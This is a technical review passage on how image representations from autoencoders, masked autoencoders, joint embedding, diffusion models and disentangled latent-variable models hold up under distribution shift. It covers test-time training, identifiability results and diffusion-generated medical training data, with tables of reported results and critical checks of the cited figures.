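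The first quantity, $b$, is the accuracy lost because the original linear layer uses the features badly. The second, $s$, called shift sensitivity, is the accuracy loss that remains after retraining that layer.

The table gives percent accuracy on shifted data, averaged over the methods of each kind. The first number in each cell is for the original linear layer, obtained by subtracting $b$, and the second is for the retrained one. In the sprites dataset, color perfectly predicts one of three shapes during training. The lymph-node slides and satellite images come from *WILDS*, and the satellite figures are for the worst group. For the rows marked "with cue", the team sampled the training data so that an image's source, such as the hospital, perfectly predicted its label.

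| Task | Autoencoders | Joint embedding | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph beside a digit | 50.6 → 79.9 | 51.3 → 86.1 | 50.7 → 51.5 |
| Shape of colored sprites | 33.4 → 52.5 | 33.4 → 82.7 | 33.3 → 44.0 |
| Lymph-node slides | 55.2 → 86.9 | 81.0 → 89.8 | 79.4 → 86.8 |
| Lymph-node slides, with cue | 65.1 → 83.1 | 76.8 → 80.9 | 67.5 → 73.4 |
| Satellite images | 15.5 → 22.8 | 22.3 → 29.6 | 28.7 → 35.6 |
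| Satellite images, with cue | 14.9 → 18.3 | 19.7 → 26.9 | 20.4 → 25.7 |

With the original linear layer, models from all three kinds of training performed at chance on the two synthetic tasks, so the usual test would have shown no difference between them. Retraining that layer showed that the unsupervised encoders had learned about the photographs, while the supervised encoder had learned almost nothing about them. This fits the explanation that supervised training stops learning new features once a simple one predicts the label.

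The synthetic tasks are extreme, however, because the cue never fails in training. When color predicted shape only imperfectly, a retrained layer recognized shapes almost perfectly from supervised or joint-embedding features, but its accuracy stayed around 50% with autoencoder features.

On the original lymph-node slides, the autoencoders matched supervised training only after retraining on a tenth of the labeled data from the new hospital. Without those labels, their accuracy was 55.2%, barely better than guessing. The autoencoder features contained the information about tumors, but the rule for predicting tumors from them did not transfer from the old hospitals to the new one. This may also be why adding a $p(x)$ objective did not help the text classifier on CivilComments.

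When the hospital predicted the label, autoencoders scored highest, followed by joint embedding and then supervised training. Shi and colleagues say supervised training scored 10 points below joint embedding, but the averages they report differ by 7.5. The supervised score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

Shift sensitivity, the drop in accuracy under distribution shift, can make a weak model look good. On the original satellite images, the autoencoders' accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, from 27.8% to 22.8%, while the supervised network's fell by 37.7 points, from 73.3% to 35.6%. The supervised network was still 12.8 points more accurate after the shift.

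### Masked autoencoders

The autoencoders in that comparison were small and of older designs. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, trained much larger encoders with a harder reconstruction task. Their method, MAE, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into a grid of patches, typically 196.
2. Remove a random 75% of the patches, leaving 49.
3. Run the encoder, a vision transformer, on the visible patches and their positions.
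4. Insert the same learned placeholder vector at every hidden position, and have a small decoder predict the missing pixels.
5. Update both networks to reduce the squared error on the hidden patches.
6. After training, discard the decoder and give the encoder whole images.

If $H$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the pixels of patch $i$ and $\hat x_i$ the prediction, the loss is proportional to

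$$L = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\hat x_i-x_i\|^2 .$$

When most of an image is hidden, the network can't rely on the easy prediction from neighboring pixels that gave house numbers their high likelihoods. Filling in the rest requires some knowledge of objects and scenes. Raising the hidden share to 75% improved the ImageNet accuracy of a linear layer trained on the features by up to about 20 points.

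Only the decoder receives the placeholders, for a related reason. If the encoder were trained on placeholders, it would later receive whole images that contain none, so the method itself would create a distribution shift. Putting placeholders in the encoder lowered linear-layer accuracy from 73.5% to 59.6%.

He and colleagues tested robustness by fine-tuning MAE encoders on the standard ImageNet labels and then evaluating them, without further training, on four ImageNet variants: ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other corruptions), ImageNet-A (hard photographs), ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. The models had 86, 304 and 632 million parameters. The table shows error for ImageNet-C, where lower is better, and percent accuracy for the other three.

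| Test set | MAE, 86M | MAE, 304M | MAE, 632M | Supervised, 86M | Supervised, 304M | Supervised, 632M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.6 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet-C (error) | 51.7 | 41.8 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 35.9 | 57.1 | 68.2 | 27.2 | 29.6 | 33.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 48.3 | 59.9 | 64.4 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.5 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 35.6 | 37.5 | 38.0 |

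MAE pretraining made the smallest model slightly better on ordinary images but worse on three of the four variants. It made the largest model better on all four. From the smallest size to the largest, the supervised networks gained only 2.4 points on sketches, while the MAE networks gained 15.1. The benefit therefore came from combining pretraining with a large model.

Fine-tuning also contributed to MAE's accuracy. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) froze the 304-million-parameter MAE encoder and trained only a small transformer classifier on top. It reached 15.3% on ImageNet-A and 31.3% on ImageNet-R, less than the supervised network of the same size in the table. But their encoder had half as much pretraining as He and colleagues' encoder, and they augmented the training images only by cropping and flipping, while He and colleagues also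 varied brightness, contrast and sharpness for both MAE and the supervised networks.

Those augmentations may explain much of the difference, because some of them resemble the test corruptions. When Gandelsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network instead of freezing the encoder, average accuracy on the most severe corruptions rose only from 32.1% to 34.4%. They did not make this comparison on art or hard photographs, where fine-tuning might matter more.

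The MAE experiments also suggest that judging autoencoders by a linear layer, as Shi and colleagues did, can miss information in the features. With a linear layer, the joint-embedding method MoCo v3 gave better results than MAE, but MAE was better after fine-tuning even one of the encoder's 24 blocks.

### The wrong features first

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that reconstruction favors features of little use for recognition. A linear autoencoder that compresses each image to $k$ numbers keeps the $k$ directions in which the pixels vary most. Suppose photographs vary in background brightness with variance 9 and in the shape of a bird with variance 1. If the model can keep only one number, it keeps brightness regardless of the labels, because that leaves an error of 1, compared with 9 for keeping shape.

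To test this on real images, they removed part of the variation in TinyImageNet's photographs and trained a classifier on what was left. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with the highest-variance directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the lowest-variance directions, which account for only 20%. Autoencoders learned the low-variance directions last, which could explain why MAE keeps improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet. For images without backgrounds, such as digits, the features useful for reconstruction were also much more useful for recognition.

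A low reconstruction error does not guarantee useful features. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, two autoencoders reconstructed images equally well, but classification accuracy using their features was about 50% for one and almost 90% for the other, which had also been trained on the labels.

Shi and colleagues attributed their autoencoders' poor results on satellite images to reconstruction wasting capacity on fine detail, which is nearly the opposite of Balestriero and LeCun's explanation. In natural photographs, the highest-variance directions are mostly broad patterns of light and color, and fine detail has low variance. An experiment with MAE supports Balestriero and LeCun's explanation. When He and colleagues had the decoder predict only the 96 highest-variance components of each patch, linear-layer accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3%, so some of the discarded detail was useful.

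Adding noise to the input can change what an autoencoder learns, but only with the right kind of noise. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, keeping a direction of variance $\lambda$ reduces the error of a linear denoiser by

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+\sigma^2} .$$

For $\sigma^2=1$, this quantity is 8.1 for brightness and 0.5 for shape in the example above. It always rises with $\lambda$, so the ranking of directions never changes. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in their linear model, Gaussian noise has no effect on any later recognition task.

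Masking can change which features an autoencoder learns, because it favors structure that different parts of an image share. Suppose one pixel has variance 9 and is unrelated to the rest, while two others have variance 1 and always equal each other. A plain autoencoder that can store only one number keeps the first pixel. If it instead has to predict hidden pixels from visible ones, the first pixel is useless, but either of the matching pixels predicts the other.

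The benefit of masking depends on the data and the mask. In the linear analysis, masking helped on CIFAR-100, but on Arabic digits every mask larger than one pixel hurt. For MAE, hiding 75% of an image in large blocks instead of scattered patches lowered linear-layer accuracy from 73.5% to 63.9%. Choosing a mask without knowing the later task is therefore difficult.

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in a linear model whose training inputs contain irrelevant noise. Reconstruction is preferable when the noise is weak, because its augmentations can be chosen less carefully, while joint embedding is preferable when the noise is strong, because its augmentations don't have to resemble the noise as closely. In the paper's image experiments, the joint-embedding methods DINO and BYOL withstood severe corruption considerably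 better than MAE.

They also found that supervised learning was less sensitive to corruption than either approach, which seems to contradict Shi and colleagues. The results may differ because they involve different kinds of nuisance. Training with labels helps a network ignore noise unrelated to the labels, but it also encourages the network to use a background or hospital that predicts them. In the linear model, supervised learning overcomes the noise with enough labeled data, while unsupervised methods still need suitable augmentations.

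### Diffusion features and newer encoders

Other tasks can also use the internal features of a diffusion model's denoiser. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tests such features on matching corresponding parts of objects in different images under adverse conditions. Features from Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 60.84% on average, compared with 55.42% for DINOv2, although DINOv2 led by more than 4 points under geometric changes. DINOv2 also retained 92.25% of its score on clean images, compared with 88.00% for Stable Diffusion. Combining both sets of features raised the average to 61.98%.

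Diffusion features were more accurate under shift but lost a larger share of their accuracy, the reverse of the result for autoencoders on satellite images. The models differ in training data as well as method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of denoising. Matching parts may also favor features that preserve spatial detail, which matters less for naming an object.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that classifiers that are more resistant to adversarial examples tend to have features more similar to those of a diffusion model. This correlation alone does not show that the features cause the resistance. The paper then uses diffusion features as an additional training signal.

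Joint-embedding methods give the strongest results under shift among current encoders trained on images alone. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains over DINOv2 of 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. It also reports the best robustness to ImageNet-C's corruptions among the encoders it compares. The largest DINOv3 has about 7 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest MAE above, so its lead reflects scale as well as the training objective.

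*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on generated images with 14 weather and style changes, each at five strengths. Self-supervised pretraining, which includes both MAE and joint embedding, made classifiers more robust than supervised pretraining on a larger dataset. But the ranking of models changed with the type and strength of the shift, so the encoder with the best average may not be the best for a particular shift.

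Reconstruction and joint embedding are also converging. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes some methods that add patch reconstruction to joint embedding and others, such as I-JEPA, that predict the features of hidden patches instead of their pixels. A network that predicts features doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, but it isn't a generative model of images.

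### Training on the test image

Reconstruction error on a new image needs no label. Detectors use it to flag the image, but Gandelsman and colleagues used it to adapt the encoder before making a prediction. They start with a pretrained MAE encoder $f_0$ and decoder $g_0$, and train a classifier $h_0$ on the frozen features. For each test image $x$, the procedure is:

1. Make 128 copies of the image and hide a different random 75% of the patches in each.
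2. Reconstruct the hidden patches and measure the squared error.
3. Adjust the encoder and decoder by one gradient step to reduce the error.
4. Repeat for 20 steps, which gives an adapted encoder $f_x$.
5. Classify the complete image with $h_0(f_x(x))$.
6. Restore $f_0$ and $g_0$ before the next image.

The classifier $h_0$ never changes. Resetting the encoder means the method does not assume that successive images share the same shift. The encoder is frozen in training because, if it had specialized in recognition, adapting it to reconstruction would destroy features the classifier relied on.

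The table gives accuracy in percent with the fixed encoder and with test-time training. The corruptions are the most severe level of ImageNet-C.

| Test data | Fixed encoder | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 31.6 | 50.7 |
| Glass blur | 18.4 | 36.9 |
| Brightness | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Contrast | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.3 | 21.3 |
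| ImageNet-R | 31.3 | 38.9 |

Adaptation raised accuracy on all 15 corruptions, but the gains were uneven. On a century of yearbook portraits, a classifier trained on earlier decades gained only 0.2 to 1.2 points when predicting gender in the latest ones. Adaptation can also lower accuracy slightly. After 10 steps instead of 20, accuracy on the brightest images was 67.7%, below that of the fixed encoder.

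The experiment also started from a weak model. The fine-tuned MAE of the same size scored 57.1% on ImageNet-A and 59.9% on ImageNet-R without any adaptation, far above the results of test-time training. Gandelsman and colleagues avoided strong augmentations because these could expose the model to the test shifts in advance. Their experiment therefore shows that a single unlabeled image contains useful information about its shift, but not that adaptation beats careful fine-tuning.

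They explain the benefit with a linear model, in which an autoencoder finds the main direction of variation from the training covariance $\Sigma$. Adapting to a test input $\tilde x$ replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$M(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\tilde x\tilde x^\top .$$

At $\alpha=0$ the model does not adjust for the shift, and at $\alpha=1$ it discards the training data and depends on one noisy example. When the shift rotates the data, some $\alpha$ above 0 provably gives a lower average error than $\alpha=0$. In the real network, starting from $f_0$ and taking only a few small steps corresponds to using a small $\alpha$.

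The method is slower than a fixed encoder, which needs only one pass per image. Twenty steps with 128 copies involve 2,560 masked images, which together have as many visible patches as 640 whole images, and each step also requires computing gradients. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge the slowdown but do not report its size. Ten steps took half the computation and gave an average of 39.6% on the severe corruptions, about two thirds of the gain from twenty steps.

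Neighboring video frames usually share the same shift, so the work of adapting a model can be spread across them. *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023) uses the masked-autoencoder method to update the model on each frame. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) works with long videos and predicts the next frame instead of reconstructing the current one.

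## Latent variables meant to separate the causes of an image

On the lymph-node slides, autoencoder features were of little use at a new hospital until Shi and colleagues retrained the linear layer with labels from that hospital. A disentangled representation should make such retraining unnecessary, because each of its variables follows one factor of variation, such as an object's shape, its color or the lighting, and changes little with the others. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) give the example of a simulator that draws small green apples. A classifier that reads only the shape variable should do equally well on red apples or big ones.

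Without this separation, a predictor can fail on colors it never saw in training. Suppose each image shows a cube with position $p$ and color $c$, and a predictor learns to output the position from images of red cubes only, for which $c=0$. A disentangled encoder outputs $p$ and $c$. The second output never changes in training, so a decision tree ignores it and works for every color. An entangled encoder might instead output $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-c)/\sqrt2$. On red cubes the two outputs are equal, and multiplying either one by $\sqrt2$ gives the exact position. On a blue cube with $c=1$, the rule that uses the first output is off by $+1$ and the rule that uses the second is off by $-1$. Averaging the two predictions would give the correct position, but the training data can't show that the average is better, because all three rules fit the red cubes equally well.

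### Extra weight on the divergence

The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues changes one number in the objective of the variational autoencoder:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) .$$

With $\beta=1$ this is the ordinary VAE. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, split the average divergence into two parts,

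$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) ,$$

where $I(x;z)$ is the amount of information that $z$ carries about the image and $q(z)$ is the distribution of $z$ over the whole dataset. A larger $\beta$ therefore limits how much the latent variables can encode. It also pushes them towards independence, because the variables in the prior $p(z)$ are independent. Higgins and colleagues hypothesized that a model under this pressure would give each independent cause its own variable.

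The extra weight makes the model lose detail. If the decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise of fixed variance, dividing the objective by $\beta$ shows that $\beta=4$ is equivalent to an ordinary VAE that assumes four times the noise variance. Encoding something that changes only a few pixels then improves the objective little, if at all. The best value of $\beta$ also varies greatly between datasets. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for celebrity photographs.

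Many of the results were judged by changing one latent variable at a time and looking at the images. On chairs, the ordinary VAE mixed width with viewing angle and leg style, while the β-VAE separated them. On celebrity photographs, however, one β-VAE variable mixed age with gender, so changing it turned an elderly man into a younger woman.

### The rotation argument

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can be sure of finding the true factors from unlabeled images alone. The Gaussian case contains the main idea. Let $z_1$ be an object's position and $z_2$ its color, both independent with a standard Gaussian distribution, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

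$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2} .$$

Both new variables have variance 1 and their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$, so they are again independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that receives $u_1$ and $u_2$ can first rotate them back and then generate the same images as before, so the two models assign the same probability to every image. But in the second model, changing the color by 1 moves both latent variables by 0.71.

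The theorem extends this to any prior with a density of the form $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$ and at least two variables. For every such prior there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \ne 0 \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

at almost every point, so every new variable depends on every old one. The proof constructs $f$ in four steps:

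1. Replace each factor with its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert the uniform values into standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply them by an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, that has no zero entries.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

More images would not help distinguish the two models, because both fit even an infinite dataset equally well. However, the theorem covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right solution.

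Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets to see whether any would separate the causes of an image by luck. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A developer without labels cannot tell a good seed from a bad one. Copying the settings that had scored best on another dataset did at least as well as choosing settings at random in only 59.3% of trials.

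### An observed variable that rules out the rotation

A second observation about each image can remove the ambiguity. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, used auxiliary variables such as the time of a recording, and trained a classifier to tell real pairs of data and time from pairs with the times randomized. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, brought the idea to VAEs. Their model, iVAE, lets the prior depend on an observed variable $u$, which could be the time, a class label or the environment:

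$$p(x,z \mid u) = p(x \mid z)\,\prod_i p(z_i \mid u) .$$

The latent variables now have to be independent within every environment. Suppose position and color both have variance 1 in environment A, but position has variance 4 in environment B. The covariance of the rotated variables is $(\mathrm{Var}\,z_2-\mathrm{Var}\,z_1)/2$, which is 0 in A and −1.5 in B. This violates the independence assumption in B, which rules out the rotated version. If B had changed only the averages, the rotated variables would have stayed independent in both environments and the ambiguity would remain.

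Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a perfectly fitted model recovers the true latent variables, except that their order may differ and each may be transformed separately. For instance, the model might recover brightness on a different scale, but it would not mix brightness with color.

The formula also limits which shifts the model can describe, because $p(x \mid z)$ does not depend on $u$. In the model, a new hospital can change how often a dark stain occurs, but not what a dark stain looks like. The proof concerns data that the model has fitted, so it does not establish how the encoder will handle a stain absent from training.

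### Robot images with new colors and real photographs

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) separately tests shifts that are new to the predictor and shifts that are new to the encoder. The team rendered a million images of a three-jointed robot finger next to a cube, varying seven factors: the three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and color. They also took 1,809 photographs of the real platform and recorded the same seven factors.

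They trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated images with eight of twelve cube colors. Half of the models were trained on single images, and the rest on pairs that differed in one factor, with no label for which one. Pairs can reveal a rotation of the latent variables, since a change in color alone should change only one variable. The models trained without pairs learned entangled representations, as the theorem would suggest. Of those trained with pairs, 29% scored above 99% on DCI disentanglement, a measure that is highest when each latent variable helps predict only one factor.

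The team then froze each encoder and trained either boosted decision trees or a small neural network to predict the factors from the encoder's output. They measured success by the average error on every factor except color.

| Test images | Colors in the predictor's training data | New to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, the remaining colors of the eight | 1 or 4 | No | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
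| Simulated, four other colors | All 8 | Yes | Weaker, but still present for trees |
| Real photographs | All 8 | Yes | Minor at best |

In the first test, the encoder can already represent a blue cube, and only the predictor has not been trained on one. Disentanglement helps here for the same reason as in the cube calculation above. Tree-based predictors benefit more than neural networks because they split on one variable at a time, whereas a neural network can combine variables and undo a rotation. In the other two tests, the encoder itself may represent the image wrongly, so a high disentanglement score on familiar images gives little assurance that the predictions will be accurate.

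The abstract's claim that disentanglement is a good predictor of OOD performance holds mainly for the first test. Even there, the correlation does not isolate the effect of disentanglement. Among the models trained on pairs, the more disentangled ones also reconstructed images better, so they may simply have been better encoders. The link is still useful because a developer can measure reconstruction error without labels and use it to choose a model. The second test was fairly mild, because each of the four new colors lies between two training colors on the color wheel.

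Adding noise to the training images helped considerably when the encoder was tested on new data but made no difference otherwise. With noise, the average error for the cube's position in real photographs was below 5% of its range on each axis, or about 1.1 cm. But Dittadi and colleagues had designed part of the noise by eye to resemble lighting effects in the real photographs, so some of the improvement depended on knowing the shift in advance.

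### New combinations of familiar factors

A shift can also combine familiar values in a new way, such as a known shape in a place where it has never appeared. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed combinations from two datasets of simple shapes and had VAEs reconstruct the missing images. In the easiest condition, they divided each of five factors into three bins and removed one of the $3^5=243$ cells, which contained small ellipses in one corner at certain angles. In a harder condition, they removed all images with a square in the right half but kept those with squares on the left or other shapes on the right. In the hardest condition, they removed all images with any shape on the right.

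All the models passed the easiest test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled they were. When the training images had no squares on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder directly on the true factors, which are perfectly disentangled by definition. It had a lower loss than the VAEs but still failed to draw the missing combinations.

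The researchers suspected that plain reconstruction might do too little to make a model combine factors, so in a second task they gave the model two images and an instruction, such as to give the first object the shape of the second. The model learned highly disentangled variables even with $\beta=1$. But when the training data left out a whole range of combinations, its loss was about 50 in training and about 346 on the missing combinations.

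These results are consistent with the robot experiment. The test in which the decoder received the true factors shows that drawing a new combination can fail even when the representation is perfect, but a classifier does not need to draw anything. The encoder in Dittadi and colleagues' first test had also seen all the test colors during training. But the encoder can also cause failures. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), later work by Montero and colleagues found that highly disentangled models still fail on new combinations when factors interact.

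Other training methods have the same difficulty. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott and colleagues compared 17 learning approaches, including supervised ones. According to *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), the models had moderate success on some artificial datasets but did much worse on more realistic ones. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that two studies of VAEs found that disentanglement was unrelated, or even inversely related, to success on new combinations of factors. It suggests that representing each factor by a single number may be part of the problem. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) still describes the relationship as an open debate.

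### Separating only what causes the label

A classifier does not need every factor in its own variable. It needs the cause of the label kept apart from everything else. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, built a generative model with two groups of latent variables, a semantic factor $s$ and a variation factor $v$. Both affect the image $x$, but only $s$ causes the label $y$:

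$$p(s,v,x,y) = p(s,v)\,p(x \mid s,v)\,p(y \mid s) .$$

In the Waterbirds benchmark, $s$ would be the bird and $v$ the background. Under the model's assumptions, a shift changes only $p(s,v)$, which is how often each bird appears with each background. How birds and backgrounds look, and which birds count as waterbirds, must stay the same.

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 90% of training birds match their background. A new photograph shows a bird over land, and the bird's shape is twice as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird. Under the training prior, the odds that a bird over land is a waterbird are 1 to 9. The shape raises them to 2 to 9, so the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 18%. The developer can replace this prior, which an ordinary classifier does not represent as a separate term, with one in which bird and background are independent. The odds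 then become 2 to 1 and the probability 67%.

The replacement works only if the model has found the right $s$. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, fitting labeled data from a single training domain identifies the semantic factor, and that the error on OOD data is then bounded. These data include a label that depends on only one group of factors, unlike the unlabeled images in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. But if every training bird matched its background, a model in which the background caused the label would fit equally well. Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed prevailing baselines on OOD data. This supports the approach but does not prove that the model found the true cause.

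Checking that directly requires data with known causes. Causal representation learning is the field that tries to recover causal variables and the relations between them. *CausalVerse* (2025) points out that the field's simple synthetic datasets have known causes but lack realism, while on real tasks researchers can usually check only whether the predictions were good. It provides a benchmark of realistic simulated images and videos with known causes, which makes the measurement more precise but still does not test a real shift. Dittadi and colleagues' labeled photographs are a rare case of real images with known causes, because the team used a robot platform on which they could record every factor.

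*Beyond Invariance* (2026) questions whether a model should always ignore the factors that change. It measures how far each factor shifts and how much intervening on it affects the prediction, then decides separately which factors to suppress and which to preserve. For example, patients' ages may differ between two hospitals but still be relevant to the diagnosis in both.

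## Generated training data for under-represented groups and new hospitals

Developers can change the training data so that the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis, instead of separating disease from hospital inside a model. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) used diffusion models to generate extra images, including some of groups and hospitals that were rare in the training data, and trained ordinary classifiers on them. The generator runs only before training, so diagnosing a new image takes no longer than usual, whereas the generative classifiers that did well on the lymph-node slides need hundreds of passes per image.

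### Balancing two hospitals

Suppose a training set has 100 tissue images with a tumor and 100 without. Of the tumor images, 90 come from hospital A and 10 from hospital B, while the healthy images come equally from both. The probability that an image shows a tumor is then 90/140, or 64%, for hospital A and 10/60, or 17%, for hospital B. A classifier can lower its training error just by recognizing each hospital's stain. Adding 80 generated tumor images from B raises B's probability to 64% as well, so the stain no longer predicts the label.

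Oversampling would balance the numbers equally well by repeating rare examples, so that each of B's ten tumor images appears nine times. But a network can memorize ten images, including details unrelated to the disease. A generator can add variety if it combines tumors found mostly in A's images with the stain found in B's. It may not manage this, since the VAEs of Montero and colleagues often failed to generate new combinations of familiar factors.

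The generated images must show both a tumor and hospital B's stain. If the generator produced healthy tissue in all 80 images, 80 of the 130 healthy-looking images from B would be labeled as tumors, and the classifier would learn to raise false alarms on healthy tissue from B. If it produced realistic tumors in A's stain, 170 of the 180 tumor images would look as if they came from A, and the link between tumors and hospital A would be stronger than before.

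### From a diffusion model to a classifier

The method of Ktena and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on labeled images and, where available, unlabeled ones. The model receives the diagnosis and sometimes also the hospital or a patient attribute such as sex, with zeros in place of missing labels.
2. For X-rays and skin photographs, train a second diffusion model to enlarge the generated images from 64 × 64 pixels to 224 × 224 or 256 × 256.
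3. Generate images with the same mix of diagnoses as the real data. If the model receives a hospital or attribute, make each of its values equally common.
4. Train the classifier on real and generated images, and choose the ratio between them on validation data.

With a share $\alpha$ of real images, the classifier minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[L] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[L] ,$$

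where $L$ is its loss on one image. Because the real images keep their imbalance, mixing weakens the link without removing it. In the example, A's share of the tumor images becomes $0.9\,\alpha + 0.5\,(1-\alpha)$. With equal numbers of real and generated images that is 70%, so an image from A shows a tumor with probability 58% and one from B with probability 38%.

The theoretical argument for the method assumes that images of a given diagnosis and group look the same in training and in use, and that only the proportions of diagnoses and groups may change. The argument therefore covers subpopulation shift but not a new hospital that stains its slides differently, so evidence of improvement there has to come from experiments.

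| | Lymph-node tissue | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled training data | 302,436 patches, three hospitals | 201,055 images from CheXpert | 16,530 cases, Hawaii and California |
| Main test under shift | An unseen hospital | 17,723 images from ChestX-ray14 | 6,639 images from Australia |
| Generator receives | Diagnosis, hospital | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, patient attribute |
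| Unlabeled images for the generator | 1.8 million, same three hospitals | None | Yes, including Australian ones |
| Generated share in classifier training | 50% | 100% | 75% |

### Tissue, X-rays and skin

On the lymph-node slides, the best results came from generated images combined with color augmentation, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and hue. At the unseen hospital, Ktena and colleagues report a relative improvement of 48.5% over a classifier trained without augmentation, but only 3.2% over one trained with color augmentation alone, which already deals with much of the difference in stain.

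The 48.5% is hard to interpret. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues reported the gain as 7.7 percentage points in the 2023 preprint of the same work. If 7.7 points were 48.5% of the original accuracy, that accuracy would have been 16%, far below chance for a two-class task. The figures would agree if the error rate had fallen by 48.5%, from 15.9% to 8.2%, but the team may instead have changed the experiment between versions.

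Generated images helped most when labels were scarce. In one set of experiments, the researchers kept all the labels from one hospital and varied the number from the other two. On hospitals included in training, a classifier given generated data and 1 to 10 labeled images performed as well as the baseline did with 1,000. The gap between the best and worst of the three hospitals also shrank, by 20 percentage points according to the paper's text and 30 according to its summary table. However, the generator was trained on 1.8 million unlabeled patches that neither comparison classifier used. Part of the benefit may therefore come from these extra images, and another method of learning from unlabeled data might have produced it too.

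The X-ray experiment avoids most of this problem because the generator was trained on the same dataset as the classifier that used real images, although the generator also used images with uncertain diagnoses, which that classifier left out. A classifier trained only on generated images did better than the one trained on real images. On ChestX-ray14, its average AUC over five conditions was 5.2% higher in relative terms. The AUC rose by 21.1% for an enlarged heart but only marginally for a partly collapsed lung. The difference in AUC between men and women fell by 0.031, or 44.6%, which implies a drop from about 0.07 to 0.04.

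Balancing cannot explain that smaller difference, because the X-ray generator received only the diagnosis, so the team could not choose to generate more images of women or of men. Ktena and colleagues describe diffusion models as a form of regularization, which keeps a classifier from fitting accidental patterns in its training set. The result is consistent with this view, but the experiment does not show which patterns the classifier stopped fitting.

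The skin experiment tests balancing more directly. In its most skewed version, the team left at most 100 labeled images of the rarer sex in the training set. The main measure was sensitivity, the share of cases of three kinds of skin cancer the classifier caught. Training with generated images raised sensitivity by a relative 27.3% on familiar data and 63.5% on the Australian images, compared with a classifier pretrained on a large image collection. The difference between the sexes on the Australian images became 7.5 times smaller.

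Among the alternatives, oversampling improved sensitivity and slightly narrowed the difference between the sexes. RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image changes, raised sensitivity on familiar data but not on the Australian images, where it also widened the difference. When the training set was less skewed, with up to 1,000 images of the rarer sex, generated images slightly lowered performance in some cases, according to the preprint.

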